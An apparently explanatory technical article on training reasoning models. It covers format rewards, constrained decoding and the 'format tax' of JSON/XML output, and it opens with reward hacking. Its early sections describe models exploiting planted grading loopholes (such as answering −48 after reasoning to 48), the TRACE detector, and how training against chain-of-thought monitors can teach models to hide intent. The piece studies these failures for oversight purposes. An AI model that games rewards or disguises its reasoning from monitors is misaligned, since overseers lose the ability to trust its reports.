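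The monitor failed because the reasoning looked normal. Under the negative-number loophole, for instance, a model could reason as usual and then put a minus sign before its answer. Length didn't distinguish hacking models from honest ones either, since it changed in similar ways for both.

TRACE still scored above 0.8 in maths when only some of the training problems had a loophole. The researchers also used it to help find the loophole. They grouped responses by TRACE score and gave the groups to a language model to compare, which identified the problem numbers as the leak.

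TRACE has several limits, most of which Wang and colleagues acknowledge:

- It measures how early an answer is available, not whether the model cheated. A model that honestly knows the answer at once also gets a high score, as does one that keeps writing after it has solved the problem.
- It suits multiple-choice questions poorly, because a model can often guess from the options.
- It needs a starting model that doesn't already exploit the loophole, or the threshold will be too high.
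- The planted loopholes are simpler than those a developer is likely to meet in practice.
- It needs some reasoning to cut. The researchers left out Qwen2.5-1.5B under the "else" loophole because that model had stopped writing any, and the nine-token responses would pose the same problem.

They also expect that penalising high TRACE scores during training would teach models to delay the shortcut until the end of the block, though they haven't tested this.

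### When other people rely on the thinking block

Developers also read the chain of thought, the reasoning in the thinking block, to find out what a model is doing. OpenAI uses automated monitors to analyse its agents' reasoning steps as one of several layers of defence, according to its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. In a 2026 account of the safeguards for its Astra models, OpenAI describes expanding this monitoring. It has also published code and data for measuring how well monitors work, and its alignment blog reports that it added such measurements to the safety documents of several existing models.

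Monitoring a model's chain of thought works only if the reasoning is evidence of what the model is doing. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which training hard against a monitor taught models to hide their intent. Developers therefore have a reason to calculate the reward without using the chain of thought.

Attempts to keep chains of thought hidden from the reward function have failed in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for several such failures. In the most recent, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. Exposure alone doesn't establish that the models learned to disguise their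 reasoning, because that depends on whether and how the text affected the reward.

A strict rule against reading the chain of thought would also forbid most format rewards, since a program has to scan the response for tags. The case for an exception is that a pure tag check gives every text between the tags the same score, so a model's format reward doesn't change if it replaces an honest account of a shortcut with a misleading one. A reward for length, steps or wording does depend on the content, and it reinforces features that a reader might take as signs of careful work.

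The case against an exception is that a tag check can still change the reasoning indirectly, by strengthening unrelated habits such as writing code or by favouring short responses under a token limit. Developers also tend to add conditions to tag checks. When a block is empty, the obvious next step is to require a minimum length, which forces the model to write filler when it doesn't need to reason.

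Despite these side effects, a tag check doesn't reward a model for convincing the reader. It therefore creates much less pressure towards misleading reasoning than a reward for content does, though no experiment here compares the two directly.

Content rewards can also make reasoning easier to follow, as DeepSeek's language reward and the SR reward both did. But clear steps don't guarantee an honest account. SR compares the reader's two answers with each other, not with the model's answer, so a model that reasons to 48 and then answers −48 to exploit a checker could still get the full reward for its reasoning.

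OpenAI finds it reassuring that current reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, since a model that can't shape its reasoning at will should find it harder to deceive a monitor. But training can change the reasoning without any deliberate control by the model. Qwen3-8B, for example, stopped explaining itself when it was trained with a reward that shorter responses could earn.

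A developer who wants a format reward can limit how much the reward influences the thinking block by checking the tags first, then deleting the block before computing the rest of the reward. An answer extractor or judge usually needs only the final answer. The developer can still log the length of the blocks and run truncation tests on a sample, as long as neither the lengths nor the test results affect the reward.

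## Does requiring JSON or XML lower accuracy, and can training remove the loss?

Requiring JSON or XML can lower accuracy, depending on the model and how much structure is required. Many models lose at most a few percentage points when the output has one field for reasoning and one for the answer, but some have lost more than a third of their correct answers when they had to fill in a long form. JSON and XML can be much more restrictive than a check for think tags, which lets the model write anything between them. The model may have to put its reasoning into named fields and get every bracket and quotation mark right.

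The usual measure of this loss is the format tax, which is accuracy in free text minus accuracy in the required format, for the same model and task.

### How constrained decoding works

A developer can ask for JSON in the prompt, but the model may not comply. Constrained decoding uses software to enforce the format. Before each token, the software determines which tokens could continue a valid output and blocks the rest. The rules come from a grammar, which for JSON is often based on a schema that lists the required fields and their types.

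Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, give the rule for each token, which one can write as

$$p_{\text{masked}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is valid}]}{Z_t}$$

Here *p* is the model's own probability for the token *x_t* given the earlier tokens. The factor **1** is 1 for a valid token and 0 otherwise. *Z_t* is the total probability the model gave to valid tokens, and dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

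The rule checks only the next token, which can distort the model's choices. Suppose the question is "What is 10 divided by 4?" and the grammar accepts only fractions. Without the rule, the model would write a two-token answer, starting with "2" 90% of the time and nearly always continuing with ".5". The other 10% of the time, it would write "5" and then "/2". After "2", it also has a 1% chance of writing "/5", which gives a wrong answer.

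| Output | Free text | Masked token by token | Valid outputs in their original proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (right, not a fraction) | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5/2 (right) | 10.0% | 10.0% | 91.7% |
| 2/5 (wrong) | 0.9% | 90.0% | 8.3% |

The mask allows "2" because a fraction can start with it, but then blocks ".5", leaving "/5" as the only way to continue. The model is right 99.1% of the time in free text but only 10% under the mask. Discarding invalid outputs and keeping the proportions of the rest, as in the last column, would have avoided most of this loss in accuracy. Sampling exactly from that distribution is intractable for real grammars, and grammar-aligned decoding is a family of methods for approximating it.

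The example is deliberately extreme. If the prompt asked for a fraction, the model would start with "5" far more often, and the mask would distort little. Measuring the harm from masking therefore requires using the same prompt with and without the mask, which the study that started the dispute over structured output didn't do.

### The dispute over *Let Me Speak Freely?*

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared free text with three ways of getting structured output. The strictest was JSON mode, an API setting meant to produce valid JSON. The second asked for the format in the prompt, and the third let the model answer freely and then had it convert its answer to the format. They tested models including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

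Stricter methods of enforcing an output format generally gave lower accuracy on three reasoning tasks. But on four classification tasks, JSON mode often matched or beat free text, perhaps because it limited the possible answers.

The reasoning results may have other causes. On Last Letter, where the model joins the last letters of several names, every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field. The model had to answer before reasoning, so the comparison partly measured the effect of answering without reasoning first.

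Parsing errors also lower accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku averaged 86.5% on GSM8K in free text, 87.0% when the prompt asked for JSON without specifying a schema, and 23.4% when it specified one. About 60% of its JSON outputs on GSM8K had parsing errors, which probably explains most of that drop. Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors are not the main cause overall. Their best example is Llama-3-8B on Last Letter, where only 0.15% of JSON outputs failed to parse but accuracy was 38 points lower than in free text.

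In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt attributes that Llama result to the JSON-mode prompt, which told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or giving a schema. Kurt writes for .txt, which sells structured-generation software, so he has an interest in the outcome, but anyone can check his objection against the published prompts.

He also objects to Tam and colleagues' use of Claude 3 Haiku to extract answers. On one set of recorded free-text responses, measured accuracy was 35% with a strict pattern, 57% with Claude and 61% with a few hand-written patterns.

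Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks with better prompts. In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Castillo (2024) repeated Kurt's experiment with further changes. Both used Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Task | Kurt: unconstrained → constrained | Castillo: unconstrained → constrained |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% → 78% | 80.0% → 79.5% |
| Last Letter | 73% → 77% | 74.0% → 78.0% |
| Shuffled Objects | 41% → 44% | 42.7% → 43.9% |

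Castillo noticed that Kurt's unconstrained prompts for GSM8K and Last Letter also asked for JSON. Kurt's result is therefore good evidence that the mask did no harm on those tasks, but it can't show whether asking for JSON does harm. Castillo rewrote the unconstrained prompts to ask for plain text, and the structured version still did about as well as the plain-text one.

GPT-4o-mini behaved differently in Castillo's tests. On GSM8K and Last Letter, free text and schema-constrained JSON were within 1.5 points of each other. On Shuffled Objects, where the model tracks a series of swaps, free text scored 95.1% and constrained JSON 89.8%. With three worked examples in the prompt, free text scored 92.7% and constrained JSON 65.9%. Castillo concludes that Tam and colleagues may have been right even though their test was flawed.

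### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it with a token mask. They tested ten models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The reasoning benchmarks were MATH-500, 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 logic puzzles from ZebraLogic. The required structures were short, with one field for the reasoning followed by one for the answer, and responses could be up to 8,192 tokens long.

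An answer counted as correct even if the output broke the format. For MATH-500, the researchers replaced their rule-based scorer with a language model because the rules missed correct answers inside markup. This change alone reduced the average measured loss from 10.1 to 6.6 points, another case in which errors in extracting answers had been counted as errors in reasoning.

The table gives the averages for the six open-weight models over all tasks and formats.

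| Model | Free text | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 points | −8.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |

Splitting these results by task, format and use of the mask gives 144 cells. The difference from free text was statistically significant in 76 of them, and 72 of those were losses. At the 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about seven significant cells. Most of the losses were in maths (40 of 48 cells) and logic puzzles (26 of 48). Few of the GPQA differences were significant, but that test is less than half the size of the others, which makes differences harder to detect.

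To find the source of the loss, the researchers compared the same prompt with and without the mask in 72 combinations of model, task and format. They found a significant effect in 39. In 36 of those, the effect was already present when the prompt asked for the format without the mask, and in the other 3 it appeared only with the mask.

These counts slightly understate the mask's harm. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% with a format request, and 55.7% with both the request and the mask. The mask therefore accounted for 1.6 of the 5.8 points lost, or more than a quarter.

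The mask also raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, which the accuracy figures don't reflect. If validity and correctness were independent, a program that reads only valid output would receive a correct answer to about 32% of the questions without the mask and 51% with it.

Asking for a format may lower accuracy by changing how much the model writes. In 71% of about 110,000 pairs of responses, the structured response was shorter than the free-text one. Right answers most often became wrong where the length changed most, in either direction. Without the mask, 24% of the answers that were right in free text became wrong. Much of this is probably random, since the models gave one sampled response per question at a temperature of 1. Many wrong answers must also have become right, or the average would have fallen by much more than 4 points.

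Requiring a reasoning field sometimes helped. When OLMo 3.1 32B answered the logic puzzles in free text, 16% of its responses were guesses with no reasoning, and the field largely prevented this.

The loss also appeared in writing, where judged quality fell for all the models tested when the prompt asked for LaTeX. Removing the markup before judging barely changed the scores, so the judge wasn't simply reacting to the LaTeX commands.

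### Thinking first or reformatting afterwards

Lee and colleagues tested two ways to separate reasoning from formatting. In the first, the model answers in free text and a second call converts the answer. In the second, the model reasons in a thinking block before it writes the structured output. They measured changes relative to structured output written in a single pass without thinking.

| Method | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Average change |
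|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, then reformat | 42 of 72 | 2 of 72 | +6.8 points |
| Think first | 43 of 72 | 11 of 72 | +9.2 points |

Reformatting is the safer choice, although it needs two calls and roughly twice as many tokens. It also recovered part of the lost writing quality, which thinking didn't reliably do.

The average for thinking includes the general benefit of thinking, which is unrelated to formats. Qwen3-32B's free-text score on MATH-500 rose from 84.4% to 93.7% with thinking enabled, and asking for a format then barely lowered it.

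A smaller format tax doesn't always mean better structured answers. On the logic puzzles, thinking reduced OLMo 3 7B's tax from about 4 points to 1, but its free-text accuracy fell from 69.3% to 51.7%, so its structured answers were also much less accurate than without thinking. The model may have run out of tokens while it was still thinking.

### Models that lose nothing, and one that fails on XML

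Three of the four commercial models did slightly better on average when the prompt asked for a format. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano gained 2.5 each. The older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2. The gains came mostly from logic puzzles, where the template seems to have encouraged more careful work.

GPT-5.4-nano did much worse when software enforced some of the formats. On MATH-500, its accuracy rose by 2.2 points with enforced JSON but fell by 59.4 with enforced XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. GPT-5-nano didn't fail this way on the same prompt.

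Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-5.4-nano for JSON output and that the skill didn't carry over to other grammars. If so, training can remove the accuracy loss for one format without removing it for another. Masking lowers accuracy only slightly on average in open models, but a developer can't assume the same for a model and format they haven't tested.

### Two results for Claude Haiku 4.5

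In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) reports that requiring JSON lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on hard maths by 36.2 points. Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same model, but the two experiments differed in several ways.

| | Lee and colleagues | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 500 of mixed difficulty | 100 from the hardest level |
| Required JSON | A reasoning field and an answer field | 25 kinds of field, seven of them repeated for each step |
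| Token limit | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Accuracy in free text | 91.8% | 88.7% |
| Change when the prompt asks for JSON | +1.1 points | −36.2 points |

Most of the conflict comes from the token limit. Fan's long schema required the model to restate the problem, estimate its difficulty, list every known value, describe possible pitfalls and verify each step. A limit of 2,048 tokens cut off 49% of Haiku's responses, and 45 of those 49 responses were wrong. Fan then raised the limit.

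| Token limit | Responses cut off | Accuracy with long JSON |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% |
| 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% |
| 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% |

The loss is only 4.7 points at the limit that Lee and colleagues used. Shortening the schema also removes the loss. Haiku scored 90.3% with one reasoning field and one answer field, a format much like Lee and colleagues', compared with 86.0% in free text in the same set of runs.

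Difficulty matters mainly in combination with the other two factors. In free text, Haiku was nearly as accurate on Fan's problems as on Lee and colleagues' easier mix, so Fan's problems weren't too hard for it. But harder problems need longer working, which leaves less room for a long schema. On grade-school maths, Haiku scored 96.0% with or without the same long schema.

### A loss without truncation

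The long schema lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 62.3% to 34.3%. Truncation can't explain the drop, because none of the model's responses hit the token limit. Quadrupling the limit raised accuracy only from 34% to 36%.

The long JSON prompt also asks for more analysis than the plain prompt, so the content of the instructions could have caused the loss in accuracy. Fan tested this with a prose control, which asks for the same analysis in ordinary text under labelled headings.

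| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | Long JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the extra analysis accounts for about 9 points of the loss and JSON for about 19. The control is less informative for Haiku because its JSON responses were running out of tokens. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored 84.0% with JSON, higher than its score for detailed prose in the table.

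Under an equivalent XML schema, GPT-4o-mini again lost 28.0 points and Haiku lost 30.0, so the problem isn't specific to JSON's syntax.

Fan attributes the loss in accuracy to formatting and reasoning competing for limited capacity. On this account, keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and field order worsens reasoning only when a model is near its limit. The pattern across tasks fits this, since GPT-4o-mini lost 4 points on grade-school maths and far more on the hardest problems. But Fan could observe only the outputs of these closed models, so "capacity" is still just a label for whatever differs between them.

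One result for Sonnet 4.6 doesn't fit this account well, since it was supposed to be the model with capacity to spare. It scored 93% with the long schema in one set of runs, but 60% and 63% when Fan later repeated that condition. Its scores in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the API. That may be right, but because the drop occurred only with the long schema, it is still a large loss of accuracy from the required format.

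Fan also asked models to think in free text before writing the JSON in the same response. Haiku's score rose from 54.3% to 82.0% and GPT-4o-mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%. Thinking first may not explain all of the gain, because the JSON in this condition was also much shorter. Haiku scored 86.0% with a medium-length schema and no separate thinking phase, so the shorter JSON could explain its whole gain. GPT-4o-mini scored only 47.1% with that schema, which suggests that thinking first did help it.

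Accuracy can also drop when the schema has no field for reasoning. GPT-4o fell from 56.3% to 17.0% when the schema contained only an answer, but scored 58.7% when a reasoning field was included. GPT-4o-mini had a similar problem when it was forced to submit its answer through a function call. It normally wrote no reasoning before the call, and it scored 10%. When the call was optional, it rarely used the function and scored about as well as in free text.

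### The Opus 4.7 result

Fan argues, mainly from Claude Opus 4.7's results, that requiring JSON lowers accuracy even in frontier models. On 133 AIME competition problems, Opus scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% with the long schema. It solved ten problems only in free text and three only in JSON, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.092).

On GPQA Diamond, it lost 4.0 points (*p* = 0.169). Pooling the two tests gives *p* = 0.024, but Fan decided to pool them after seeing the results, and adding a third, much harder test raises *p* to 0.17. A small loss is plausible, especially with such a long schema, but the evidence isn't strong enough to overturn Lee and colleagues' finding that some recent commercial models lose no accuracy with short schemas.

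### What "no causal effect" means

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, report that structured output had no causal effect on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. They switched the output between free text and three data formats (JSON, XML and YAML) on eight tasks, and separately changed the persona in the prompt. They then used statistical tests to assign each scenario to one of five causal diagrams, according to whether the format, the instruction, both or neither affected the answers.

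The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of task and format, each counted at two significance thresholds. Two combinations showed an effect of format at the 5% threshold and three at the 10% threshold, for a total of five significant scenarios. If format had no effect, one would expect between three and four false positives. None of the XML results was significant, and one of the three significant differences was an improvement, from 94.0% to 97.7% with YAML on Last Letter.

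"No causal effect" here means that the difference wasn't statistically significant. Some samples were too small to rule out effects that a developer would care about. Yuan and colleagues used 200 GSM8K problems, for example. On OpsEval, a test of IT operations, a rise in accuracy from 25% to 33% with JSON still counted as no effect.

The result is more consistent with the other two studies than its headline suggests. Yuan and colleagues used a short structure with a reasoning field and an answer field, and GPT-4o already scored above 88% on four of the eight tasks. Fan used a similar schema and also found no loss for GPT-4o, even on hard maths. Smaller models in Yuan and colleagues' study were more sensitive to format, with effects in 7 of 24 scenarios. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, was consistently resilient.

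### Rewards for valid JSON

A developer can train a model to write good JSON without a mask by rewarding up to three things: output that parses, fields that match the schema, and correct values.

The difference is easy to see in an extraction task. The text describes an order for 17 boxes at £24 each, and the schema requires a whole number for the quantity and numbers for the unit price and the total. This object passes:

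```json
{"quantity": 17, "unit_price": 24, "total": 398}
```

Every field is present and has the right type, but the total should be 408. A JSON schema can require the total to be a number and limit its range, but it can't require the total to equal the quantity times the price. A reward for schema validity therefore gives this object full marks.

The table shows the scores for five responses to the same task. Each part is worth 1 point, and the field and value parts give a third of a point for each field.

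| Response | Parses | Fields match schema | Values correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17, 24, 408 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 17, 24, 398 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| "17" as text, 24, no total | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 17, 24, 408, closing bracket missing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A response with three zeros earns more than one with two usable numbers. The last response has every value right but earns nothing, just as a correct answer outside the tags earns nothing under a strict extractor. Optional fields and lists add more loopholes, because an empty list is often valid.

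One remedy is to reward only correct values. A value can score only if the object parses and the value is in the right field with the right type, so this reward also enforces the format. However, a model that gets no values right receives no training signal. Partial credit for including the right fields would provide one, but it could also reinforce well-formed objects whose values are all wrong.

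### What schema training has achieved

Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to turn unstructured text into structured output. They used GRPO with custom rewards on 20,000 examples, then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 more to improve its adherence to schemas, reversing the usual order. The reinforcement learning took about 20 hours on eight H100 GPUs. They report robust performance in enforcing schema consistency, which concerns whether the output is valid, not whether its values are correct.

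*Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to testing both. It introduced SchemaBench, a benchmark with about 40,000 JSON schemas, and used a fine-grained schema validator in reinforcement learning, according to *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026). Some SchemaBench tasks require only content that fits a schema, while the rest also require the model to solve maths and knowledge questions and give the answers in that format.

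Some Llama models did worse on the questions after schema training that left out collected JSON, one of the paper's data sources. The researchers conclude that learning to follow schemas hardly helps models reason within them. With the full training data, both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning improved performance on downstream JSON tasks. Training can therefore help, but practice at filling in schemas alone doesn't seem to be enough.

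The tool-calling experiment in *GDPO* also showed that a model can lose format compliance with little change in accuracy. Without the division by the standard deviation, compliance vanished while accuracy hardly changed, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the failure.

None of these results shows that a reward for valid JSON removes the format tax, because showing that also requires measuring accuracy in free text. Suppose a model scores 80% in free text and 70% in JSON before training, and 72% and 71% afterwards. Its tax has fallen from 10 points to 1, but 8 of those 9 points come from lower accuracy in free text and only 1 from higher accuracy in JSON.

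The best evidence that training can remove the accuracy loss is indirect. Some commercial models don't show this loss, and Yuan and colleagues note that OpenAI fine-tunes its models to understand complex schemas. Lee and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell whether such fine-tuning, other training or scale is responsible. They ask whether developers of open models should make robustness to formats an explicit training goal.

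### Sampling rollouts under a grammar

A developer could also apply the mask during training, so that every rollout follows the grammar. A format reward then provides no training signal, because every finished rollout earns it. Rollouts that hit the token limit can still be invalid, which may be why only 92.2% of Lee and colleagues' masked outputs were valid.

Masking causes a problem in training because the rollouts no longer come from the model that the optimiser updates. In the fraction example, the model would write "2/5" in 0.9% of its free responses, but it writes "2/5" in 90% of the masked rollouts. The software can calculate GRPO's ratio of new to old probabilities with or without the mask. No experiment here compares the two options, but their effects follow from the formulas.

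If the software uses unmasked probabilities for both, the ratio starts at 1 and nothing looks wrong. But the model is then trained mostly on responses it would rarely write without the grammar. Because "2/5" is wrong, training makes the model less likely to start with "2", even though starting with "2" nearly always leads to the right answer in free text. Training also makes "/5" less likely after "2", which moves probability back to ".5", which the grammar forbids.

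If the software records masked probabilities during sampling and compares them with unmasked ones during the update, the ratio is wrong even before the model changes. For "/5" after "2", the masked probability is 1 and the unmasked one is 0.01, so the ratio is 0.01 when it should be 1. With a lower clipping limit of 0.8, this token has no effect on the update if the advantage is negative, and only a hundredth of the effect it should have if the advantage is positive.

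Using masked probabilities for both is consistent, as long as the developer also uses the mask after training. In the example, the mask makes "/5" certain after "2", so the model learns only from the first token, where it has a choice, and it learns to start with "5". However, the loss never directly discourages forbidden tokens, so the model may not learn the format and may depend on the mask permanently.

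A developer who wants to train the unmasked model can instead correct for the mask by weighting each rollout by the product of its *Z_t* values. The weight is 0.01 for "2/5" and 1 for "5/2", which restores the original proportions of the valid outputs. In a long response, the product has hundreds of factors and can become tiny and unstable. The correction also can't recover "2.5", because the mask prevents the model from writing it.

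Schall and de Melo, in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helped base models but frequently hurt instruction-tuned ones on generation tasks. Constrained decoding might therefore help at the start of training from a base model and hurt later, though they compared finished models rather than stages of one training run.

Structured output can also make responses more alike, which would leave GRPO with fewer differences to learn from. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) measured this with requests such as "Name a tree", which have many equally good answers. Asking for a serialization format lowered the answers' average surprisal, a measure of how unusual they are, from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. The effect on training could be small, because only six of the 44 models showed a significant change individually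 and naming a tree is very different from solving a maths problem.

Most of these problems shrink if the mask applies only to the final answer. Lee and colleagues cite a method by Nguyen and colleagues that recovers accuracy in a single pass by letting the model reason freely until a trigger switches on constrained decoding. In training, this method would leave the sampling probabilities unchanged throughout the thinking block and distort them for at most the few tokens that another program has to read.
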